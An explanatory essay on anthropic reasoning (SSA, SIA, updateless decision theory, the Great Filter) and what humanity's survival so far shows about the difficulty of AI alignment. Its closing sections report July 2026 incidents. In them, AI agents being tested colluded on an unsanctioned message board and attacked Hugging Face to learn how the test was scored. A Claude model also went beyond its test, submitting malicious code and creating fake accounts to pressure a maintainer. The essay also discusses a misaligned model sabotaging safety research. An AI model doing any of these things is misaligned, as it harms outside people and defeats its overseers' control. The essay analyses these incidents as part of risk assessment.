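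But an AI capable of destroying its makers might also spread through space. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong essay that develops a remark by Hanson, argues that we should then see such AIs, or not exist because one had already used up our planet. If a thousand civilisations in our galaxy had reached our stage, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of creating an AI that spread visibly, the chance that none did would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶. If AI of this kind is the main danger we face, few civilisations can have reached our stage, so most of the filter is behind us. If most of the filter is ahead, something else probably stops civilisations before they create such an AI.

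Several commenters tried to get around this by arguing that if AIs expand at almost the speed of light, any young civilisation would have little warning before one arrived, and so would see an empty sky. Another participant replied that if such expansion were common, AIs would long ago have occupied most places where a late civilisation like ours could develop. Our existence this late would still be surprising, whether one considers the number of observers like us or their share of all observers.

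An AI might also destroy its makers and then stay where it is, for instance because its goals require few resources. Garrett suggests that military AI could trigger a nuclear war that ends both the civilisation and its machines. But he acknowledges that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel, so his theory works only if nearly all of them fail too. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that civilisations with advanced AI might instead send out probes and archives that we would not notice. In that case, the silence is weaker evidence about how many such civilisations there are.

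None of this is direct evidence about whether alignment is easy or hard. People with a well-aligned AI might spread across the galaxy, just as a misaligned AI might, and we see neither. An empty sky is evidence against civilisations that often produce visible expansion, whoever controls it. It favours hard alignment only if failed alignment usually leaves nothing we could see and successful alignment usually leads to something we could.

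### If most people like us are simulated

Grace assumes that people in our situation exist only on planets that have not yet colonised space. Xu, whose post draws on interviews with Shulman, points out that a civilisation that spread through space could run computer simulations of its past. If simulated people are conscious, they could vastly outnumber the original ones. SIA would then favour worlds where some civilisations spread and run such simulations.

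Suppose that, for each galaxy, a successful civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation as would exist if young civilisations were common but always failed. Other things being equal, SIA then favours the hypothesis that civilisations succeed and run these simulations by a trillion to one. SIA most favours worlds with just enough successful civilisations to occupy nearly all the available resources. More young civilisations than that would add almost nothing to the total number of people in our apparent situation.

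A person who accepts this reasoning should think that they are almost certainly in a simulation. If we set that possibility aside and consider only people who are not in simulations, Grace's conclusion still holds, and SIA again favours obstacles ahead. A simulated civilisation may also have a short future, since simulating billions of people on one planet takes far less computation than simulating a civilisation spread across the stars. Xu does not endorse SIA, but argues that its supporters should accept this argument if they accept Grace's.

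Simulations could also make the number of people like us depend on how hard alignment is. SIA favours easy alignment if civilisations that solve it run more simulations of people like us than misaligned AIs do, and hard alignment if misaligned AIs run more, perhaps to study the species that built them. Nobody has good evidence about which would run more.

### From evolution to alignment

SIA strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because the difficulty of evolving it determines how many people reach our position. The difficulty of alignment mostly affects what happens afterwards. In the earlier example of a million planets, people live on every planet before the danger whether alignment is easy or hard, so under SIA the odds between easy and hard stay even until their planet survives. Leaving aside simulations and alien expansion, our existence today is no evidence that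 alignment is easy, even for someone who takes it as overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Carter's selection effect is also weaker for alignment than for evolution. Nobody was alive before life began, so it is natural to use a reference class that contains only beings whose planets produced life. But many people live before the danger from AI arrives, and leaving them out of the class needs a justification that Carter didn't need.

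The mathematics of hard steps applies more directly to alignment. Suppose alignment requires four discoveries in sequence, and researchers have ten years before someone builds a dangerous system. Whether each discovery takes 50 years on average or 5,000, civilisations that succeed will have made one about every two years. Their historians could learn little from this pace about how hard the work was, because it would have been almost the same if the work had been a hundred times harder.

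Survivors could still learn something from having survived. The chance of success is about 1 in 18,000 if each discovery takes 50 years on average, and less than one in a trillion if each takes 5,000. In a single world, survival therefore favours the easier case by about 85 million to 1, even though the dates of the discoveries add almost no evidence. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real research doesn't proceed at a constant rate: one idea can speed up the next. The effect applies only to survivors. People who are still waiting for the danger see the same early years whether they will later succeed or fail, so for them slow or rapid progress is ordinary evidence.

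Shulman and Bostrom's use of crows and octopuses suggests that survivors could also look at how safety methods perform on AI systems too weak to threaten anyone. People would live to record these results whether the methods worked or failed, so the results, like the evidence from echolocation, are informative under any choice of reference class. They also have the same weakness as the evidence from octopuses, because a method that works on a weak system may not work on a much more capable one.

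## Should an agent update on its survival, or keep to the policy it would have chosen beforehand?

SSA and SIA can give survivors different probabilities, and no experiment will show which rule is right. Some researchers therefore ask what survivors should do instead of what they should believe. Suppose you could decide in advance how everyone in your situation will act. To find the best policy, you need only the prior probabilities of the possible histories and a view about which outcomes are better. A 2015 addition to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* takes this approach and advises people to think of themselves as all their copies at once, which makes most reasoning about self-location unnecessary.

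Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, makes this a general rule that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. The policy can still depend on evidence, as when someone plans to carry an umbrella if the sky is dark. But the agent must also consider how its choice affects histories that the evidence has since ruled out.

### Twenty rooms and one bet

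After the case of the billion red rooms, Yudkowsky used a case with smaller numbers to argue for the opposite answer. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know and makes 20 copies of you. If the digit is 1, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it is 0, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake in a green room, so by Bayes' rule you should be 90 per cent sure that the digit is 1.

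Everyone in a green room now gets the same offer. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies, and you know that the others in green rooms will reason exactly as you do.

| Digit | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 gain $1 | 2 lose $3 | +$12 |
| 0 | 2 gain $1 | 18 lose $3 | −$52 |

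Before you go to sleep, the two totals are equally likely, so accepting is worth −$20 on average. When you wake in a green room, you calculate 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60. So you would hope before going to sleep that your copies will refuse, but want to accept once you woke in a green room.

The conflict also arises for agents who don't care about copies, such as the ones Yudkowsky imagined who want only to maximise the number of paperclips. Accepting creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. Beforehand, accepting loses one paperclip on average, but to an agent in a green room, it seems to gain 0.6 on average.

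Yudkowsky inferred that agents who could rewrite their own reasoning would stop updating on this kind of evidence. But he disliked this conclusion, because refusing to update would also remove his argument against being a Boltzmann brain. One participant replied that an updateless agent doesn't need to decide whether it is a Boltzmann brain. It acts for both cases, and nearly all the good it can do is in the cases where it isn't one.

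Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies should divide responsibility for their joint decision. If the digit is 1, you are one of 18 people deciding, so you divide your 90 per cent probability by 18 and get 5 per cent. If it is 0, you are one of two, so you divide your 10 per cent probability by two and also get 5 per cent. The two cases then have equal weight, and the bet looks bad again.

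### The same bet with marbles

A reader called Psy-Kosh proposed a version of the problem without copies. Twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. An unknown digit determines whether they get a bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or a bucket with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble without seeing anyone else's, and everyone with a green one gets Yudkowsky's offer.

The calculation is the same as before, but here nobody's existence or identity is in doubt. A person holding a green marble should clearly be 90 per cent sure that the bucket is mostly green, as Yudkowsky agreed. If the conflict were a reason not to update on waking in a green room, it would also be a reason not to update on drawing a green marble.

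The mistake is to apply the 90 per cent to the full $12. The 90 per cent already reflects that nine times as many people hold green marbles if the bucket is mostly green. But the $12 comes from one decision that all 18 of them make together, and each of them counts the whole amount.

Either of two changes to the rules removes the conflict. First, suppose each person with a green marble decides on a separate bet for the whole group, so there are either 18 bets or two. The value of accepting, calculated in advance, is half of 18 × $12 minus half of 2 × $52, or $56. On average ten people hold green marbles, so this comes to $5.60 each, the same figure they calculate after updating. Second, suppose instead that the organiser picks one person with a green marble at random to decide for everyone. Each holder has a 1 in 18 chance of being picked if the bucket is mostly green and a 1 in 2 chance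 if it is mostly red. Being picked therefore brings the odds that the bucket is mostly green from 9 to 1 back to even, so the person should refuse.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses an example by Paul Christiano in which the calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time can lead to the same mistake. You think a mathematical statement is 50 per cent likely to be true, and the calculator reports that it is true. Suppose the universe is so large that many copies of you can make the same bet on the statement, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 per cent of the copies see this report, and if it is false, 1 per cent do. Someone who updates to 99 to 1 and then also counts how many copies will bet acts on odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. Someone who plans in advance starts from even odds and counts the copies once, which in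 this case gives the ordinary Bayesian answer of 99 to 1.

### Odds that depend on what you value

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) built a theory on the idea that we need to settle only what an agent should decide. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability of tails is one half under SSA, with her awakenings as the reference class, and two thirds under SIA.

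Armstrong asks how much she should pay, at each awakening, for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is x and she wants the largest total profit, a policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares about the average profit per awakening, the two coupons bought after tails count as one, and the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x. She should then pay at most 50p. The first price matches SIA's probability and the second matches SSA's, although neither calculation used a probability for tails on waking.

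We can't tell from her behaviour which rule she believes, either. She will pay up to 67p if she uses SSA and counts both purchases after tails, or if she uses SIA and counts only the one she is making.

How much a selfish person should pay depends on whom they count as themselves. Suppose the coin determines whether one or two identical people are created. Someone who values only their own body should pay up to 67p, because that body might never have existed on heads and so had less to lose. Someone who thinks of whoever exists on heads as themselves should pay at most 50p.

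On Armstrong's view, the choice of reference class also becomes a choice about whose welfare to average. If Beauty averages over other people as well as her own awakenings, her price rises to about 57p with one other person and about 66p with a hundred. Adding outsiders to SSA's reference class similarly moves its answers towards SIA's.

Armstrong applies this to the presumptuous philosopher. A philosopher who cares about the total winnings of all the philosophers like them should bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because many more of them would win if that bet were correct. A philosopher who cares only about their own winnings should bet at even odds. Neither has to claim that the physicists are wrong.

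He treats the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose humanity's survival and some unrelated event are equally likely, and you can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if the other event happens. Someone who cares about average welfare will choose the second, because survival would mean a larger population, and £1 would then raise the average less. This choice looks like pessimism about survival, but it results from averaging, since the person considers both events equally likely.

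Armstrong's simplest cases involve identical agents. For agents who differ, he relies on beliefs that come true if everyone concerned holds them, such as "we will make the same decision". Under his theory, agents should look for such beliefs and act on them, though they may still have to negotiate over who gains most.

A participant in *Anthropics*, a discussion of these puzzles, thought that updateless decision theory leads in practice to one particular rule for updating. Another replied that which rule it leads to depends on what you value. If so, the theory turns the dispute between SSA and SIA into a question of ethics without settling it.

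### Why one might update anyway

DiGiovanni thinks this gives beliefs too small a role. He argues that people want to know how the coin landed, and that their answer should not change because they have become less selfish. He defends combining either SIA or SSA with a wide reference class with evidential decision theory, in which you treat your choice as evidence about the choices of people like you.

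The main objection is that this combination can lead to a guaranteed loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, with a few cents added in her favour. At each awakening, someone offers her a second bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, again with a few cents added. Under SIA, tails has a probability of two thirds, and she knows that on tails she will accept twice and win $10, so the second bet looks slightly favourable. But if she takes every bet, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

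DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet, she will. If she can't, she has a new decision to make when she wakes. He argues that she should then act on what she believes at that point, since the history in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He accepts that this won't persuade someone who treats planning from the prior as a basic principle.

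Beauty loses money for the same reason that the marbles case goes wrong. SIA gives tails extra weight because tails has two awakenings, and she then counts the winnings from both. If she used SIA but counted only the current bet, she would expect to lose about $3.33 and would refuse. So the case is an argument against combining SIA with counting both bets, but not against updating in general.

### Paying for a world that cannot exist

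Counterfactual mugging is a harder case, because the person who would benefit does not exist. Omega, an imaginary being who reliably predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

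Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. The digit is 8, so the world in which you collect the money is logically impossible. Nesov thought this made no difference, because before you know the digit, you can plan for both answers as you can for a coin.

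Nesov's Omega predicts what you would do in the impossible case by editing your reasoning. At the step where you work out whether the digit is odd, Omega replaces your result with the opposite answer, then runs the rest of your reasoning.

A critic in the comments asked what would happen if Omega's question were about the number 0 instead of a remote digit. There is no objective answer to what you would do if 0 were odd, so Omega's prediction would depend on its programming. But there is a definite answer to what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was odd, because Omega can run your reasoning on that message. Nesov replied that knowledge about a remote digit is confined to one place in your mind, so Omega can change it cleanly. Facts about small numbers affect almost everything you think, which makes the edit harder but, in his view, not fundamentally different.

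Checking the digit yourself makes the prediction harder to define. Suppose Omega needs to know whether you would have paid if the digit were odd and you had verified it. The digit is actually even, so a correct calculation would have shown you that. A comment on *In defense of open minded UDT* suggests that in the imagined world where the digit is odd, people who check would find it odd. But then Omega has to imagine a change in how calculation works as well as in the digit.

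Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discussed a rule based on proof length. A false statement can be used to prove both that you pay and that you don't, but one proof may be much shorter, and Omega could base its prediction on the shorter one. But someone might find a very short proof of the digit's parity, which could change Omega's prediction even though nothing about you had changed.

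The same post gives the best argument for paying. Suppose an AI can't compute the digit but has to write a program that will be able to, and that will meet Omega in its place. Choosing whether the program pays amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on unknown digits at all, it should make the program pay. The program will then hand over the money even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

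### Where should ignorance of mathematics begin?

An agent that always behaved like that program would need permanent starting probabilities for mathematical statements, and would have to keep giving weight to worlds it had since proved impossible. The strongest objection is that nobody agrees on what those probabilities should be. Everyone can agree on 50 per cent before a fair coin is tossed, but there is no obvious state of mathematical ignorance from which to set the probabilities. A person who doesn't know a remote digit of pi already knows a great deal of arithmetic, and someone who knew no arithmetic couldn't make a plan.

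The starting point changes what the agent does. If it begins with even odds on the digit, it should pay the $100. But if it begins after a calculation has reduced the probability of an odd digit to 0.5%, the expected prize is $50 and the expected payment is $99.50, so it should refuse. Logical induction constrains beliefs only in the long run, so it allows either probability on any particular day.

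One reply is that the person who builds an AI has a definite starting point, which is what they know when they write the program. This may settle what kind of AI to build, but it doesn't settle which earlier state of ignorance someone who is already reasoning should return to. An AI built a year later might also make different choices only because it was built later.

Another participant in the 2012 discussion thought that updateless reasoning should not extend to mathematics. An agent uses ordinary observations to locate itself within a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it learns from a proof which worlds belong in that collection, it has reason to evaluate the whole policy again. The participant tentatively answered that the agent should not pay.

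One can also describe the offer without impossible worlds. Omega is paying you to make a decision that doesn't depend on the digit, and the question is whether the money is worth more than the use you could make of knowing the digit. For a remote digit of pi it may well be, because almost nothing else depends on that digit. The case for ignoring the difficulty of alignment is much weaker, because that difficulty is connected to most of what people know about training AI systems, and a decision that ignored it would have to ignore much of that knowledge too.

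An updateless agent also runs into trouble if its starting probabilities include every possibility. According to *In defense of open minded UDT*, such an agent will probably fail to learn, because some strange possibilities will lead it to "obey random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A commenter replied that any Bayesian could have this problem. Someone might give a high probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and nothing they saw in life would count against it. Reasonable starting probabilities would solve the problem in both cases. Both kinds of agent have this problem when a god leaves no evidence, but an updating agent can stop obeying a god whose existence it has disproved. An updateless agent may go on obeying if that god would have rewarded its obedience in the world now ruled out.

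### Early and late filters

In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, Wei Dai used the policy view to challenge Hanson's and Bostrom's reaction to the Great Filter. In his first scenario, Omega will toss a coin, either in one minute or in five years, and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The later toss is clearly better, since it gives everyone five more years if the coin lands heads. But Omega leaves the choice to your future self, one day before the five years are up, and acts now on a prediction of what that self will choose. Your future self will already have lived through those years and may be tempted to choose the early toss, because they would then have already survived it.

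In the second scenario, you find a button. A million years ago, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a coin. On tails, Omega did nothing. On heads, if Omega predicted that you would press the button, the device destroys the Earth just after you do. If Omega predicted that you wouldn't, the device destroyed the Earth a million years ago. Wei Dai argued that you should press the button, even though the Earth's survival makes leaving it alone look safe, because a policy of pressing gives the Earth another million years if the coin landed heads.

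He concluded that if a late filter is the better choice, learning that the filter is late should not count as bad news. Hanson replied that late filters are better from a God's-eye view, but that people who know they have passed every earlier filter still have reason to be discouraged when they learn that the largest one is ahead. Hanson described himself as "stuck in ordinary decision theory", and wanted information that would help him and his descendants given their current position.

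Another participant explained why both could be right. If you could choose when the toss happens, a late one would be better. But if you are already alive after the time of an early toss, learning that the toss was early is good news, because a late one could still kill you. Wei Dai conceded that he didn't really know the purpose of calling something good or bad news, and that he might be wrong about it.

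They agreed more closely about what to do. Hanson's example has three equally likely worlds. Two have an early filter and one civilisation each like ours, and the third has a late filter and three such civilisations. Suppose that preparing for a late filter uses one unit of each civilisation's resources and brings it a benefit worth b units if the filter is late. If all five civilisations prepare, they use 5 units and gain 3b, so a planner who cares about the total should want them to prepare if b is more than 5/3. Someone who uses SIA gives the late filter a probability of 3/5 and reaches the same threshold. Wei Dai also thought that the extra spending Hanson supported could be justified on utilitarian grounds without SIA.

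### Cutting the safety budget

Suppose a civilisation has survived its first powerful AI systems and is about to build stronger ones. It must decide whether to continue a safety programme. As before, alignment was equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of surviving the first danger was 90 per cent if it was easy and 1 per cent if it was hard. Surviving the second danger is worth 100 units, and the programme costs 5 units.

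| Alignment | Chance of surviving the second danger without the programme | With the programme | Net value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 92% | −3 |
| Hard | 1% | 41% | +35 |

If people learned nothing from surviving, the programme would be worth 16 units on average, and they should keep it. An agent who updates puts the odds that alignment is easy at 90 to 1. The programme is then worth (90 × −3 + 35)/91, or about −2.6 units, so the agent cuts it.

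An agent who plans before the first danger works out the value of a policy of keeping the programme if humanity survives. The probability that alignment is easy and humanity survives is 45 per cent, and the probability that alignment is hard and humanity survives is 0.5 per cent. The policy is worth 0.45 × −3 + 0.005 × 35, or about −1.2 units, so this agent also plans to cut the programme. That value is the first agent's figure multiplied by 45.5 per cent, the chance of reaching the decision, so the two agents would agree whatever the programme cost. If it cost only one unit, for example, both would keep it, even though alignment is probably easy.

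King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, gives a general reason for this agreement. If people who died became ghosts who could do nothing, no outcome would change, so the best policy should not change either. But nobody would disappear, so there would no longer be any reason to treat survival differently from other evidence. For dangers that began before anyone could plan, Armstrong assumes that how a decision came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices and outcomes are the same.

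The difficulty of alignment may be a mathematical fact, but that doesn't change this calculation. An updateless agent can plan in advance to end the programme if the civilisation proves that alignment is easy. It will then end the programme if the proof appears, because continuing would not help people in the world where alignment is hard. The worlds ruled out by the proof matter only if someone like Omega makes what happens in one world depend on what people do in another.

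The agents can disagree when many planets face the same decision. Suppose alignment is equally difficult on a million planets, and the programme costs only 2.3 units. Its net value is then −0.3 if alignment is easy and +37.7 if it is hard. If alignment is easy, 90 times as many planets survive, so a planner who cares about the total compares a loss of 90 × 0.3 = 27 with a gain of 37.7 and keeps the programme. An agent who updates to 90 to 1 in favour of easy alignment, and also counts the planets that will decide as it does, acts on odds of 8,100 to 1 and cuts the programme. It has counted the surviving planets twice, which is the mistake from the green rooms. An agent who updates under SIA and considers only its own planet agrees with the planner.

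People who plan in advance can also disagree because their values differ. Suppose that in the original example the −3 and +35 are changes in each survivor's welfare, and the number of people stays the same. A planner who cares about total welfare on the million planets will cut the programme, and so will one who averages over everyone who lives before or after the danger. A planner who averages over survivors alone gives the two cases equal weight and keeps the programme. These three planners act on odds of 90 to 1, 48 to 1 and 1 to 1 respectively, the same odds that SIA and the two versions of SSA gave. Someone who wants to reach the third result by choosing a policy beforehand has to explain why the number of planets that survive should not matter.

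Finally, a plan can affect the first danger as well as the second. Suppose some engineers will work on safety now only if they expect the programme to continue afterwards, and that if alignment is easy, their work would raise the chance of surviving the first danger from 90 to 95 per cent. If we count only the value of surviving both dangers, a policy of keeping the programme is worth about 41.5 units beforehand, and a policy of cutting it about 40.5. But once humanity has survived the first danger, an agent who updates will want to cut the programme, because the engineers have already done their work. DiGiovanni's agent would make a binding promise beforehand if it could, but without one it would cut the programme. An updateless agent would keep the programme without a promise, and engineers who understood this would have reason to trust it.

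## What has survival up to 2026 shown about alignment?

By December 2026, no AI system had caused human extinction. How strongly this supports the view that alignment is easy depends on how many times more likely we were to survive until now if alignment is easy than if it is hard. If no system so far could have killed everyone, our survival was almost certain either way, so it is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

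Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that by now someone would have built a system capable of causing extinction. Suppose also that such a system would certainly have killed everyone if alignment is hard, but would have had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so if alignment is easy. The chance of being alive today is then 0.99 if alignment is hard and 0.9999 if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so someone who started with a 20 per cent probability that alignment is easy should now raise it to 20.2 per cent.

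More generally, let c be the chance that such a system would have existed by now, and let d be the chance that it would have killed everyone. Then

likelihood ratio = (1 − c × d if easy) / (1 − c × d if hard)

The ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − c), no matter how deadly misaligned systems are. The table uses the same values of d and changes only c.

| Chance that a system able to cause extinction would have existed by now | Alive now if alignment is easy | Alive now if alignment is hard | Likelihood ratio | Probability that alignment is easy, starting from 20% |
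|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% | 99% | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 | 21.7% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 50% | 1.99 | 33% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 10% | 9.9 | 71% |

Even people who belong in the lower rows should not attribute their survival entirely to easy alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a capable system existed should lower that figure to about 17 per cent after surviving, because if alignment is hard, people survive only if no such system exists.

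In the top row, SSA and SIA give almost the same result. If alignment is equally hard on many planets, the ratio is 1.01 under SIA, about 1.005 under SSA with everyone in the reference class, and 1 under SSA with only survivors in it.

Survival so far is also consistent with the most pessimistic predictions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by giving away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The book predicts extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, so even a reader who fully accepted it would have had no reason to expect extinction before then.

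### Why the risk has been low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models as low. The argument combines claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how likely Anthropic would be to stop the resulting harm. For example, the report claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

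METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

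The reviewers agreed because they judged that the models couldn't cause extinction, and this makes survival weak evidence about alignment. People would survive such models whether or not anyone had aligned them. If the reviewers had found that the models could have killed everyone and that alignment training had stopped them, this would have been strong evidence that alignment is easy. Even then, most of the evidence would have come from whatever convinced the reviewers, and survival itself would have added little.

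METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) gives a related explanation, that today's agents can do remarkable things but not reliably, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. Unreliability would protect people even if an agent were misaligned, so survival is uninformative about alignment under this explanation too. Skorburg does not expect the gap to last.

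The limits of AI models' capabilities are getting harder to determine. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what it could do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

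So the top row of the table seems about right for the period up to mid-2026, but it may not be for long. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, thinks nobody can confidently limit the risk even over a few months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that researchers don't know whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce one capable of overpowering humanity. If that happened, we couldn't have predicted it from a long safe record with weaker systems.

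### Which designs came first

Someone could reject the top row because they think humanity has already had a narrow escape. The LessWrong participant who looked for a consistent reason why AI has killed nobody so far held a view like this. They suspected that a superintelligence needs much less computing power than today's largest models use. If so, researchers might have stumbled on a fatal design years ago, such as a system trained from the start to pursue goals in the world. Instead they developed language models, which first learn to predict human writing. On this view, our survival is evidence that the less dangerous designs came first.

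Someone in 2010 might have thought that goal-driven agents and language models were equally likely to become broadly capable first, and that the agents would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone while the language models would have none. Being alive today would raise that person's probability that language models came first from 50 to 67 per cent. Reading the research papers of the past fifteen years would raise it to nearly 100 per cent, and once they knew the order, their survival would be no further evidence about it.

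A critic in the same exchange replied that we can look at the past to see whether we survived for a consistent reason or only through several pieces of luck, and thought the record clearly showed luck. The critic also thought that misalignment would have killed people in almost none of the ways history could have gone up to then, because AI systems were still at least one major change away from being able to kill them. Anyone who agrees with that is back in the top row.

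The critic conceded that survival could count for a little where our knowledge of the past is incomplete. The papers record which designs people tried, but not what the untried ones would have done. But survival here is mainly evidence that fatal designs are hard to find by accident, not that a powerful system is easy to align once someone has built it.

Any protection that early language models gave has also weakened. Developers now turn language models into agents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the rise of these agents to 2025, when programmers began giving them hours of work at a time.

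### How today's models behave

Survival has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, so almost any direct test of alignment is more informative. Even on a poor test, which a well-aligned system passes 55 per cent of the time and a badly aligned one 50 per cent, a pass has a ratio of 1.1. The serious disagreement is therefore about how to interpret the behaviour of existing models.

Hubinger, who wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks current models are quite well aligned, but he worries that people have met only the easy version of the problem. Every misaligned character a model has adopted so far has been easy to recognise as misaligned, and some have been absurdly exaggerated. Hubinger expects the problem to get harder when models are capable enough that nobody can tell whether they are misaligned.

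One critic replied that alignment has turned out easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. The critic said older arguments for doom had wrongly predicted that AI would race through the human range of ability in minutes and that intelligent systems would always behave like ruthless optimisers. The critic's plan for stronger systems resembles a proof by induction. If one model is aligned, people can use it to supervise a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to supervise the next. As support, the critic cited an experiment in which non-experts, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model.

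Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and that it might well work. But he pointed out that a misaligned model could be dangerous without being able to take over the world. Developers use each model to help build the next one, so a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its own goals on to its successor, leaving the takeover to that model. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reading and checking what models do, which the induction plan would eventually have to work without.

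They also disagreed about whether each step will be small enough for one model to oversee the next. Hubinger thought the gap between successive models was growing, because measures such as the length of task a model can complete rise exponentially. Another commenter replied that the same data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that scores based on how often one model beats another have also risen steadily. Nobody in the discussion could say which scale measures the difficulty of oversight.

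The critic thinks today's good behaviour was considerably more probable if alignment is easy than if it is hard. Hubinger thinks it was likely either way, since people can still catch and correct most bad behaviour. The failed predictions seem to favour the critic, because they count against one well-known account of why alignment would be hard. They count much less against Hubinger's account, which predicts good behaviour at this stage and trouble later. People who accept the same record can still disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, remarks that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

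### The incidents of July 2026

The direct evidence got worse in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

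Anthropic's models also attacked real targets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a Claude model gained access to outside computer systems during tests built by one partner company. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported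 no harm.

These incidents can count as near misses, so the earlier distinction between how often accidents happen and how deadly they are applies to them. They provide evidence about frequency, but the frequency varies enormously with the situation. Nine runs in 43 is about one in five. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, or logs of a model's actions, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In a later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found no incidents as severe beyond the four already known. None of these figures is a rate for AI agents in general, because all the tests concerned hacking and Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that its released models normally have.

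The incidents don't show how deadly a misaligned AI could be. Nobody died, but there was little reason to think these models could have caused extinction, and surviving an accident is evidence about its deadliness only if it might have been fatal. The incidents can show how often models misbehave, but we have no relevant experience of what would happen if a far more capable system attacked outside computers as readily as Mythos 5 did in the institute's test.

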